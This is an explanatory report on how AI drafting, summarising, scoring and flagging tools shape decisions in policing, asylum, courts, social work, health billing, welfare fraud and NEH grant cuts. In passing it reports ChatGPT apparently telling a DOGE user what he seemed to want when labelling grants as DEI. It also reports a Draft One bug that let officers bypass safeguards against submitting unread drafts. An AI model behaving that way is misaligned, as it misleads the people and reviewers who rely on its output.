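Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. A police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that testing had cut report-writing time by 82%. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, describes a more rigorous test, a preregistered randomised trial in one police department. Officers who used Draft One did not write reports any faster. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved. Results elsewhere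 vary. A department that saves no time may have officers who read their drafts properly, which would be good for accuracy.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Customers told a trade publication that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places, according to the ACLU. Some mistakes are obvious. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. Others are harder to catch. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, saw an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, according to their memo, which GeekWire obtained. A reader who wasn't there would see nothing odd in such a sentence.

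A supervisor who approves the report is unlikely to notice that software drafted it. In a later study by Adams and colleagues, 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, judged 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. They identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance, according to the ACLU of Oregon. Adams found the AI text "better" in a narrow sense, on objective measures of the writing. Axon ran its own double-blind study, in which 24 outside experts assessed the quality of narratives written with and without Draft One. Such ratings help to judge the prose, but a reviewer has to compare a report with the recording to judge whether it is true.

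The recording usually survives, but Axon designed Draft One to discard the draft when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects officers to save every version they type in a word processor. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors, and that without the draft nobody can tell whether the officer or the software introduced a mistake. EFF has the better argument, although a saved draft would show only what the officer changed. California has since required police to keep first drafts.

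The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer edited. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list its AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One", which appear in the disclosure it puts in each one. Axon has also told one department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

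### Prosecutors who refuse AI-drafted reports

In September 2024, King County's prosecutors became the first in the country to announce publicly that they would not accept AI-drafted police reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). Their spokesperson said they wanted cases to hold up in court and did not want a simple, unintended error to spoil good police work (FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*). The defence can use a false statement in a sworn report against the officer, even if the officer merely overlooked it. The prosecutors did not rule out accepting such reports once the technology improves.

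Other prosecutors have been less strict. The prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, urged caution as more of the state's police departments adopted AI drafting in 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

Axon says the officer remains responsible for a complete report, according to Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024). That is a reasonable rule about blame, and few people are better placed to correct the draft than the officer, who was at the scene. But the doctors in Biro's simulation were also responsible for their messages, and they still missed most of the faulty drafts.

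### Asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two AI tools when it decides asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in claimants' home countries. The European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a neutral summary of an asylum interview from the high-risk class, but the EU's rules do not apply in the UK.

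The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. The summariser had two eight-week trials. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. In the policy search pilot, 50 caseworkers with the tool and 30 without logged 484 cases between them, and the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

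Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but it meant the pilot could not show what caseworkers do with a bad summary. Even after this filtering, about six of the only 26 caseworkers who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. It does not give the sample size and acknowledges that the pilots were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants. It checked for over-reliance only by asking caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. The Amazon shoppers described earlier often underestimated how much summaries influenced them, so the caseworkers' answers are weak reassurance. The evaluation did not check whether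 facts missing from a summary were also missing from the decision.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search up to 50 pages for its source.

### After the rollout

The Home Office gave all its asylum caseworkers the policy search by July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that nobody requires them to check the AI's output against its source. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read the summary and then the transcript without comparing them line by line.

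Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes come from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes slightly too far, because people can read a long document faster when they already know the outline. But they also tend to look for what the outline led them to expect, so they can easily miss a fact the summary left out.

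Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from the live system, and 45 (22%) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries, including those that had failed or been flagged, and 30 failed again, or 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, contrasts both figures with the pilot's 9% (Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*). The reviewers may have applied different standards, so the comparison is uncertain. Open Rights Group also estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of cases, assuming four full months of use. The tool became operational only on 27 April, so the true share may be a little higher, though still well under 1%.

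According to Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists do not find it useful for getting oriented in the case or score it two or lower for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for omissions alone cannot fail it. A specialist could still fail a summary with a large gap by judging it useless for orientation, but the published failure rate is least informative about omissions, which readers have the most trouble noticing.

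Claimants know what they told the interviewer and can correct the interview record, but they never see the summary. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that they "are not specifically told AI has been used". Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presented a legal opinion in March, which concludes that not telling them is probably unlawful. The barristers also saw possible breaches of data protection and equality law. Their opinion gives claimants arguments for a legal challenge, although a campaign group commissioned it and it is not a court ruling.

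Caseworkers made many poor decisions before the summariser arrived. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard. Of 252 caseworkers who answered a survey, 84% thought senior managers put quantity before quality. A good summary might remind an overstretched caseworker of a fact they would otherwise have missed, but a caseworker with a target to meet also has a reason to skim the transcript. Removing the approved tools would not necessarily keep AI out, since inspectors found that staff had broken the rules by using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters.

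Nearly three quarters of the caseworkers surveyed often or always worked on an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer normally also decides the claim. A caseworker who did the interview may remember something that the summary leaves out.

In October 2026, the inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information.

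### From a research aid to a court filing

A lawyer asks an AI tool for cases that support an argument, and the tool produces a name, court, date and perhaps a quotation for a case that does not exist. The lawyer cites the case in a brief, which the opposing side and the judge then read. Tools that look up real documents before answering make this less common but don't prevent it entirely. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products. Newer versions of these products may do better.

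Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions about hallucinated content in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR (2025)) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill (2026)). The growth could come from more AI use, closer checking or both. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. Almost every entry is therefore a mistake that somebody caught, and the database can't show how many fabricated citations went unnoticed.

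Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases a brief cites, because a fake one will embarrass the other side. Judges and their clerks can check them too. Opposing lawyers will also look for real cases that favour their client and that the brief should have mentioned.

A fabricated citation caught in time does not always affect the outcome. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. The other side and the court still lose time and money on cases that don't exist.

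### Errors that reached a ruling

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Henry Wingate of Mississippi paused enforcement of a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey ruled in a securities case about a biopharmaceutical company, MeriTalk reports. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

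Both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors (ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). In letters that the committee's chairman published in October 2025, the judges said a law clerk in Wingate's office had used the AI tool Perplexity and a law school intern in Neals's office had used AI. The judges also blamed staff for entering the orders on the docket too early, FedScoop reports, but both judges had signed them (The Washington Times, 2025).

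Opposing lawyers can check a brief for fake citations before a judge rules, but the parties here saw these errors only once they were in a ruling. The parties found the mistakes fairly quickly because they knew the case and had lawyers. Someone without a lawyer might not have recognized a misquoted statute or known how to ask a judge to withdraw an order.

Lawyers' mistakes can also reach a ruling. In many US courts, the winning side drafts an order for the judge to sign. A fabricated case could pass from the research tool to the brief and then into the order without anyone looking it up, if the opponent does not appear or misses it. Charlotin's database includes some judicial decisions, but such an order would appear there only if someone later challenged it.

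### Social work records

Social workers use AI tools to transcribe meetings and draft notes about children, parents and adults who need care. Companies market these tools for administrative tasks such as note-taking, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. But other social workers and managers read the notes when they decide what support someone should get or whether a child is safe at home.

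The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI and data, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025 (CASCAIDr (2026)). Many reported saving time. *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's own account, suggests that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care (Parker (2026)). Practitioners also found it easier to build relationships and saw benefits for their work-life balance.

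But the researchers found that harmful inaccuracies could enter official documents, and CARE (2026), a Christian charity, mentions reports of false warnings about suicidal thoughts in such records. A false warning could make a colleague doubt a parent's ability to look after a child, and a missing warning could be worse. The institute's interviews can't show how often either happens, and the researchers spoke to the people who write the notes rather than the people described in them.

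Social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write but get little training, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers also disagreed widely about how accurate the tools are and who should oversee them. Local authorities mostly assessed whether the tools saved time, and paid less attention to how the tools affected people receiving care. According to CARE, 85 local authorities now use them.

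### Who has the source and a reason to check

| Document | Who answers for it | Decision | Who could check it against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's brief | The lawyer | A judge rules on the dispute | The opposing lawyer, usually before the ruling |
| Judge's order | The judge | The order binds the parties | The parties, only after the ruling |
| Police report | The officer | A prosecutor charges, a judge sets bail, a defendant considers a plea | The defence lawyer, often after charges and bail |
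| Asylum summary | The caseworker who relies on it | The caseworker grants or refuses protection | The caseworker, before the decision; the claimant never sees it |
| Social work note | The social worker | Colleagues and managers decide on care or protection | The person described, if they see the note and a recording or transcript survives |

Of these documents, a lawyer's brief is the most likely to be read by someone with both the source and a reason to check it, because the opposing lawyer's job is to find its faults and the cited law is public. A defence lawyer has just as strong a reason to check a police report, but checking it against the recording may take hours, and a defendant jailed because they can't afford bail may accept a plea deal before anyone watches it.

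An asylum caseworker could check a summary against the interview transcript, but has little reason to look for faults in something that saves time. After a refusal, the claimant's lawyer can compare the reasons in the decision letter with the interview record. Even without seeing the summary, the lawyer could find a false statement or a missing fact that should have changed the result. Many flawed refusals come to light at this stage. Of the refusals that a Home Office unit withdrew before an appeal hearing in 2024, 74% were wrong or partly flawed. But by then the claimant has already been refused, and some claimants never appeal.

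Social work notes are probably the least likely of these documents to be checked closely. Lawyers may go through the file if a case goes to court, but most decisions about care never get that far. A parent or an older person who wants to correct a note must first find out what it says, and may then have only their own word to set against the official record.

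## When billing codes and priority flags decide

A code or a flag can affect someone's care without anyone reading it, whereas a social work note has an effect only if a colleague reads it. Suppose Marta's benefits office records her mobility as "no significant limitation", an entry from a fixed list. Software can then take points off her claim, leave her out of a home-visit scheme and count her in the annual statistics without anyone opening her file. It could not use the sentence about the stairs this way unless a person or a language model interpreted it first.

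Labels pass easily between systems because they are short, every computer reads them the same way, and someone has usually written a rule for what happens next. They also leave out more than a summary does. The handler could have added the two days in bed to the page of notes, but not to a label chosen from a list of four.

### From a visit note to a payment

American healthcare depends on such labels. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, notes that the same clinical documentation supports treatment, communication between providers, billing and audits. After a visit, a coder or software turns the doctor's note into two kinds of code. One gives the level of the visit, which for a returning patient runs from 1 to 5 and depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The other gives the diagnoses. The clinic sends both to the insurer,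 which pays more for a higher-level visit.

Diagnosis codes also affect how much insurers receive, through a system called risk adjustment. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to people over 65, and the government pays them more for members whose diagnosis codes from the previous year include certain serious conditions.

Suppose a doctor says that a breathless patient possibly has heart failure, and the AI scribe leaves out "possibly". Under US rules, outpatient coders may not code a diagnosis that the doctor only suspects, so the missing word turns a code for breathlessness into a code for heart failure. The clinic may then be paid more for the visit, and the insurer more for covering the patient. Two years later, the insurer's software may hold up a prescription for a drug that is dangerous in heart failure. Liu and colleagues found that AI summaries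 rarely turn a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one, but a code for heart failure cannot express any doubt.

If the doctor later corrects the note, the old code stays in the insurer's records until somebody sends a corrected claim. A missing code can also do harm, because an insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment when it has no record of the diagnosis that would justify it.

### Whether AI scribes raise coding intensity

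Coding intensity, the level or severity of the codes that providers bill, seems to rise where providers adopt AI scribes. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, an analysis by the health data company Trilliant Health, examined outpatient visits in six large health systems that had publicly adopted the tools. HLTH (2026) reports that the claims ran from 2018 to 2024 and that visits shifted towards higher codes in every system. Medwave (2026), a billing company, cites two 2026 studies. One found roughly $22 million in extra spending on maternity claims, and the other projected up to $2.3 billion in added costs across the industry, which would be less than a tenth of one percent of US health spending.

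Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said investors, insurers and providers all acknowledged in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Advisory Board, 2026). They agree less about why.

One explanation for the higher codes is that doctors used to bill too little. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, suggests in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that incomplete notes, poor coding habits or fear of prosecution for false claims led them to under-code. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, the health system Riverside said that clinicians often finish their notes long after an appointment, forget part of what they discussed and therefore don't bill for it. If so, the higher codes are correct, and insurers had been getting some of the work for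 free.

The other explanation is overcoding. Scribes often suggest codes that a doctor might not have included, according to Advisory Board, and vendors advertise the extra income. HLTH mentions one that promises about $13,000 per clinician a year in recovered revenue. Some platforms also search the whole chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but, perhaps for good reason, never listed. The audit of three commercial scribes showed that drafts can also include examinations that never happened, which could be used to support a bill.

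Doctors who spend less time on notes could also see more patients. In a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doctors who used a scribe brought in roughly $3,000 more a year, or about $58 a week. One extra appointment a week could produce that much, as could a couple of visits billed one level higher. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a multisite study that found only modest time savings, but even a few minutes a day would make room for one more appointment a week. The UCSF study does not establish which explanation is correct, and its doctors were volunteers in one health system.

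Claims data can't show whether higher codes are justified, because a level 4 code looks the same whether the scribe captured a complex visit or exaggerated a simple one. To find out, independent coders would have to listen to recordings of visits and compare their own codes with the ones the clinic billed. Codes were also rising before scribes arrived. The US health department's inspector general found that the number of hospital stays billed to Medicare at the highest severity increased by almost 20% between the 2014 and 2019 financial years, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. Part of any increase after a hospital adopts a scribe may therefore be a continuation of that older trend. There is fairly good evidence that codes have risen, but only poor evidence of how much of the rise is unjustified.

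Insurers have begun lowering claims without waiting for better evidence. HCC Buddy cites a policy brief by Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (*npj Digital Medicine*, December 2025), which reports that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. These rules apply to the billing code, so they also affect doctors who write their own notes. A doctor who handles a complicated case but writes only a brief note may now lose part of the fee, which is another reason to buy an AI scribe.

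### The predicted length of stay

Numbers can shape decisions in the same way as codes. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. This is useful for planning, because families and care homes need to know roughly when someone will go home.

In November 2023, patients and relatives of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The news outlet STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff could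 hardly use their own judgement if the goal applied to each patient, and had more freedom if it applied to the average across many patients, though anyone who extended one stay would then have had to shorten another.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum describes the estimate as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true of the software while the plaintiffs are right about the company, because the estimate can still determine who loses care if managers judge employees by how closely they follow it.

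The company also raises defences that do not depend on what the tool did. According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), it argues that federal Medicare law overrides the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the mandatory appeals process and that they sued the wrong company.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process. These documents could show how often staff departed from the estimate and what happened to them when they did. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which the court had not yet approved. In August the two sides were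 still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add another defence, against the claim that customers had paid too much for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' side).

### A thousand cases and time for two hundred

A flag can also determine who gets any attention. Suppose a social services department receives 1,000 referrals a month, 60 of them urgent, and its staff can look into 200. Software ranks all 1,000 and flags the top 200, which include 45 of the urgent ones.

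| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Not flagged, never reviewed | 15 | 785 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The software helps staff find 45 of the urgent referrals among the 200 they review, compared with about 12 if they picked 200 at random. But nobody looks at the other 15 urgent referrals, and no employee decides to ignore them. Staff could make each of their 200 decisions carefully without helping those 15 people.

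The department's records contain only the first row of the table. They show that 45 of the 200 reviewed referrals were urgent, and they would show the same however many urgent referrals were in the unreviewed pile. A manager can use them to calculate how often a flag is right (22.5%), but not what share of the urgent cases the software finds (75%). Some missed cases will never be discovered, and others will be discovered when the person ends up in hospital, by which time the department may not connect the event with a low rank several months earlier.

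Staff could look for misses by checking some unflagged referrals at random, but they would have to do fewer reviews elsewhere. Finding no misses in a small check would also be weak evidence that there were none. If staff checked 50 of the 800, they would have nearly a four in ten chance of finding none of the 15 misses.

A low rank does more damage when staff don't get to the end of the list. If they could review all 1,000 referrals within the month, the software would only change the order, and an urgent case at the bottom would wait instead of going unseen. That wait can still be disastrous for a child in danger, even if it would be harmless for a pension query.

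### Stroke scans

US rules for stroke-triage software rely on this difference. The software searches brain scans for a blockage in one of the large arteries, a common cause of stroke, and alerts the team if it detects a possible one. It leaves every scan in the specialist's queue, so a specialist should still read the scans it does not flag. If everyone uses it that way, a missed blockage delays treatment, which matters a great deal in a stroke, but a specialist will still read the scan.

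In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned healthcare providers that the software was for prioritising scans and not for diagnosis. Information from real-world use had suggested that some of them did not know this. In its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA stressed that the software cannot rule out a blockage and that some products may not even check every artery in which one can occur. Relying on them for a diagnosis could therefore lead to missed or late treatment, injury or death. The FDA did not report any actual injuries or estimate how common the misuse was. It updated the letter in July 2023 to add a study of real-world performance but left its advice unchanged.

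In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the doctor Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance on the software may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under severe time pressure. That pressure makes the software useful, but it also makes it tempting to treat the absence of an alert as good news. Someone waiting for a specialist at three in the morning sees that the software has found nothing and turns to the next patient, in practice acting on a diagnosis the software hasn't given.

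### Benefit claimants under suspicion

In fraud detection, being flagged is usually worse than being overlooked. From 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to give benefit claimants a risk score, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained data on more than 6,000 people flagged in 2017, all of whom had applied for a benefit that compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. The journalists found that the system flagged too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. People in these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely than others to be suspected.

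The system was also largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Like the 15 urgent referrals, these people were missed, but they benefited from it.

Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also said that people entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the system flagged them. This may be a good answer to the charge that software refused anyone's claim, but it doesn't address the harm caused by waiting for a decision. The agency delayed payments during investigations, and some parents could not pay for basic necessities. A parent who stays home with a sick child loses wages that month and may be unable to pay the rent, even if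 the agency correctly approves the benefit later in the year.

The score could also influence the investigator. Amnesty International describes two kinds of check. In the standard kind, caseworkers allow for the possibility of an honest mistake. In the other, a separate department with far greater powers investigates suspected crime. Lighthouse Reports found that claimants with the highest scores went to the fraud investigators. Those investigators could clear them, but they met each claimant as a suspect, and some of that suspicion probably remained because of anchoring.

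Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. According to IMY's decision, the agency under inspection replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the risk profile a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because the system was no longer in use, so it did not rule on whether the system had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring the profile back.

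France still uses a similar system on a much larger scale. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million scores a month. A low income, unemployment or a disability benefit raises a person's score. In January 2026, twenty-five organisations were asking France's highest administrative court to ban the algorithm. CNAF (2026) calls the model a decision aid that helps inspectors choose which files to check. The agency also selects files in other ways, such as when its computers detect an inconsistency.

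The agency's own ethics committee was less sure of this description. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (CNAF, 2025), a court could treat the score as an automated decision if the score determines the outcome, even though a person takes part. The national rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, also warns in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) that targeting some groups too heavily leads to checking them too heavily, and criticises how poorly the effects of automation on the people it selects are evaluated.

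The best argument for such scores is that an agency cannot investigate everyone, and that caseworkers who choose by instinct may be as prejudiced as an algorithm. Random selection would be fairer but would mean checking many more innocent people for each fraud found. This argument depends on how well the scores work, so an agency can make it only if it measures whom they wrongly select and whom they miss. It doesn't support Viseth's claim that selection does no harm.

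### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In spring 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, set out to cancel grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds museums, archives and research. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes how they chose the grants. NEH employees had already rated grants by how much they promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

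ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a project to restore the oldest surviving Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the project celebrated historic architecture and culture. It gave the same answer for a project to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The judge, Colleen McMahon, suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them.

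Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet, with a yes-or-no column and a one-line "DEI Rationale" for each grant. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He noticed that some of them made no sense and asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. DOGE refused, then wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

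Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were an "intermediary step". The government suggested that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. DOGE had ended 1,057 grants solely because of the DEI label. The ruling permanently bars the government from giving effect to the terminations, and NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

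It is less clear that ChatGPT's answers changed which grants survived. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and DOGE spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. It may well have cancelled the Albany house's grant whatever ChatGPT answered. If so, the labels mostly gave DOGE written reasons for decisions it had already made, and helped a mass cancellation look like a review of individual grants. That would be a different harm from misleading an honest reviewer with a bad flag.

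### When a flag is only a prompt

Viseth, UnitedHealth and Fox all defended their systems by saying that people made the decisions. That defence works for someone the software has flagged if the review does them no harm and the reviewer can examine the evidence and disagree without being punished. When a radiologist opens a flagged scan and sees healthy arteries, the check has taken a few minutes and the patient is unharmed. In Sweden, the review did harm parents, because their money stopped. If STAT's report is right, a UnitedHealth employee who disagreed with the estimate risked missing a target.

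An organisation can test whether its reviewers really disagree with the software. In the referrals example, staff found that 155 of the 200 flagged cases were not urgent, which would be good evidence that staff had read the cases. At NEH, nobody could point to a case in which the person using the tool had rejected its answer. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since the software may be right most of the time. But an organisation that cannot report the rate has little basis for saying that its flag is only a prompt.

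Even from a high rate, the department would learn nothing about the 800 referrals that nobody opened. Those people had no flag to prompt attention to their cases. The defence can hold for them only if someone reviews their cases anyway, soon enough for the delay not to matter, as specialists are supposed to do with unflagged brain scans. When staff can't get through the whole list, the organisation must instead show that the ranking finds more of the urgent cases than any other method within its resources. The software in the example would easily beat a random choice, but it might not beat an experienced social worker who skimmed all 1,000 referrals for a minute each, which would take about 17 hours.

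It also matters whether a flag gives the reviewer something specific to check. A risk score only gives an investigator a reason to be suspicious of the whole person. The Swedish agency told Computer Weekly that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If that data shows that a parent was at work on a day they claimed to be at home with a sick child, a caseworker can ask about that day, and the parent can explain. The employer may have recorded the wrong day, so even this flag would be a poor reason to stop the payment before asking the parent.

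## When the tool is put to a new use

The Swedish agency used its risk score for its intended purpose, choosing whom to investigate. Other tools end up influencing decisions that nobody considered when choosing their risk tier. This can happen when a vendor adds functions, an employee gives a general assistant a new task, or an AI's output becomes a component of another system.

### From taking notes to suggesting a diagnosis

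AI scribes show how a vendor can change a tool's use one update at a time while the doctor keeps opening the same app. A scribe that began by transcribing consultations may later summarise them, draft referral letters and match billing codes to what the doctor said. It already has access to the conversation and often the patient's record, so suggesting a diagnosis or a test may take little more than a new instruction to the language model.

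In Australia, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates devices there, classes an AI scribe's recording, transcribing and summarising as administrative. A scribe is likely to be a device if it suggests a diagnosis, treatment or test that the clinician did not state, ranks patients by urgency or draws its own clinical conclusions.

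If a patient complains of thirst and tiredness, a scribe that records both is not a medical device. It becomes one if it adds "consider type 2 diabetes" when the doctor never mentioned diabetes. Similarly, a scribe can offer the code for diabetes once the doctor has named the disease, but it becomes a device if it infers diabetes from the thirst. In a more extreme example from the TGA, a scribe saves its own notes, decides which follow-up tests are needed and orders them without asking anyone.

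Marketing alone can make an AI scribe a medical device. The TGA describes two scribes with identical functions, of which only one is a device, because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. A scribe with an "insights" button that suggests treatments is a device even if it carries a disclaimer. The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design, and expects makers to prevent foreseeable misuse through design before relying on warnings.

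The guidance is hardest to apply to summaries of old records. In one of its examples, a scribe that drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record counts as administrative because it "does not determine what is relevant". But software that condenses 200 pages of history into one page has to determine what is relevant. Under another passage in the guidance, a tool that selects information is a device only if it does so to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. A maker of summarizing software would presumably rely on that passage.

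A maker whose update turns a scribe into a medical device must remove the function, stop supplying the product until it is on the national register, or check whether an exemption applies. The exemption covers software that only gives recommendations to health professionals, does not replace their judgement and shows how it arrived at each recommendation. The software also must not analyse information from another medical device. Exempt software does not need to be on the register, but it is still a medical device and must meet the safety and performance requirements.

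### Eight scribes out of twelve

During an earlier TGA review of its AI rules, developers claimed that their scribes only summarised, while users reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified (RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes the report). The TGA then looked at the products themselves. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, describes how the TGA identified suppliers and asked them to provide information voluntarily.

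Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration found about 100 suppliers of AI medical scribes, 40 of which responded, and examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the regulator needed more information about the other two, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026).

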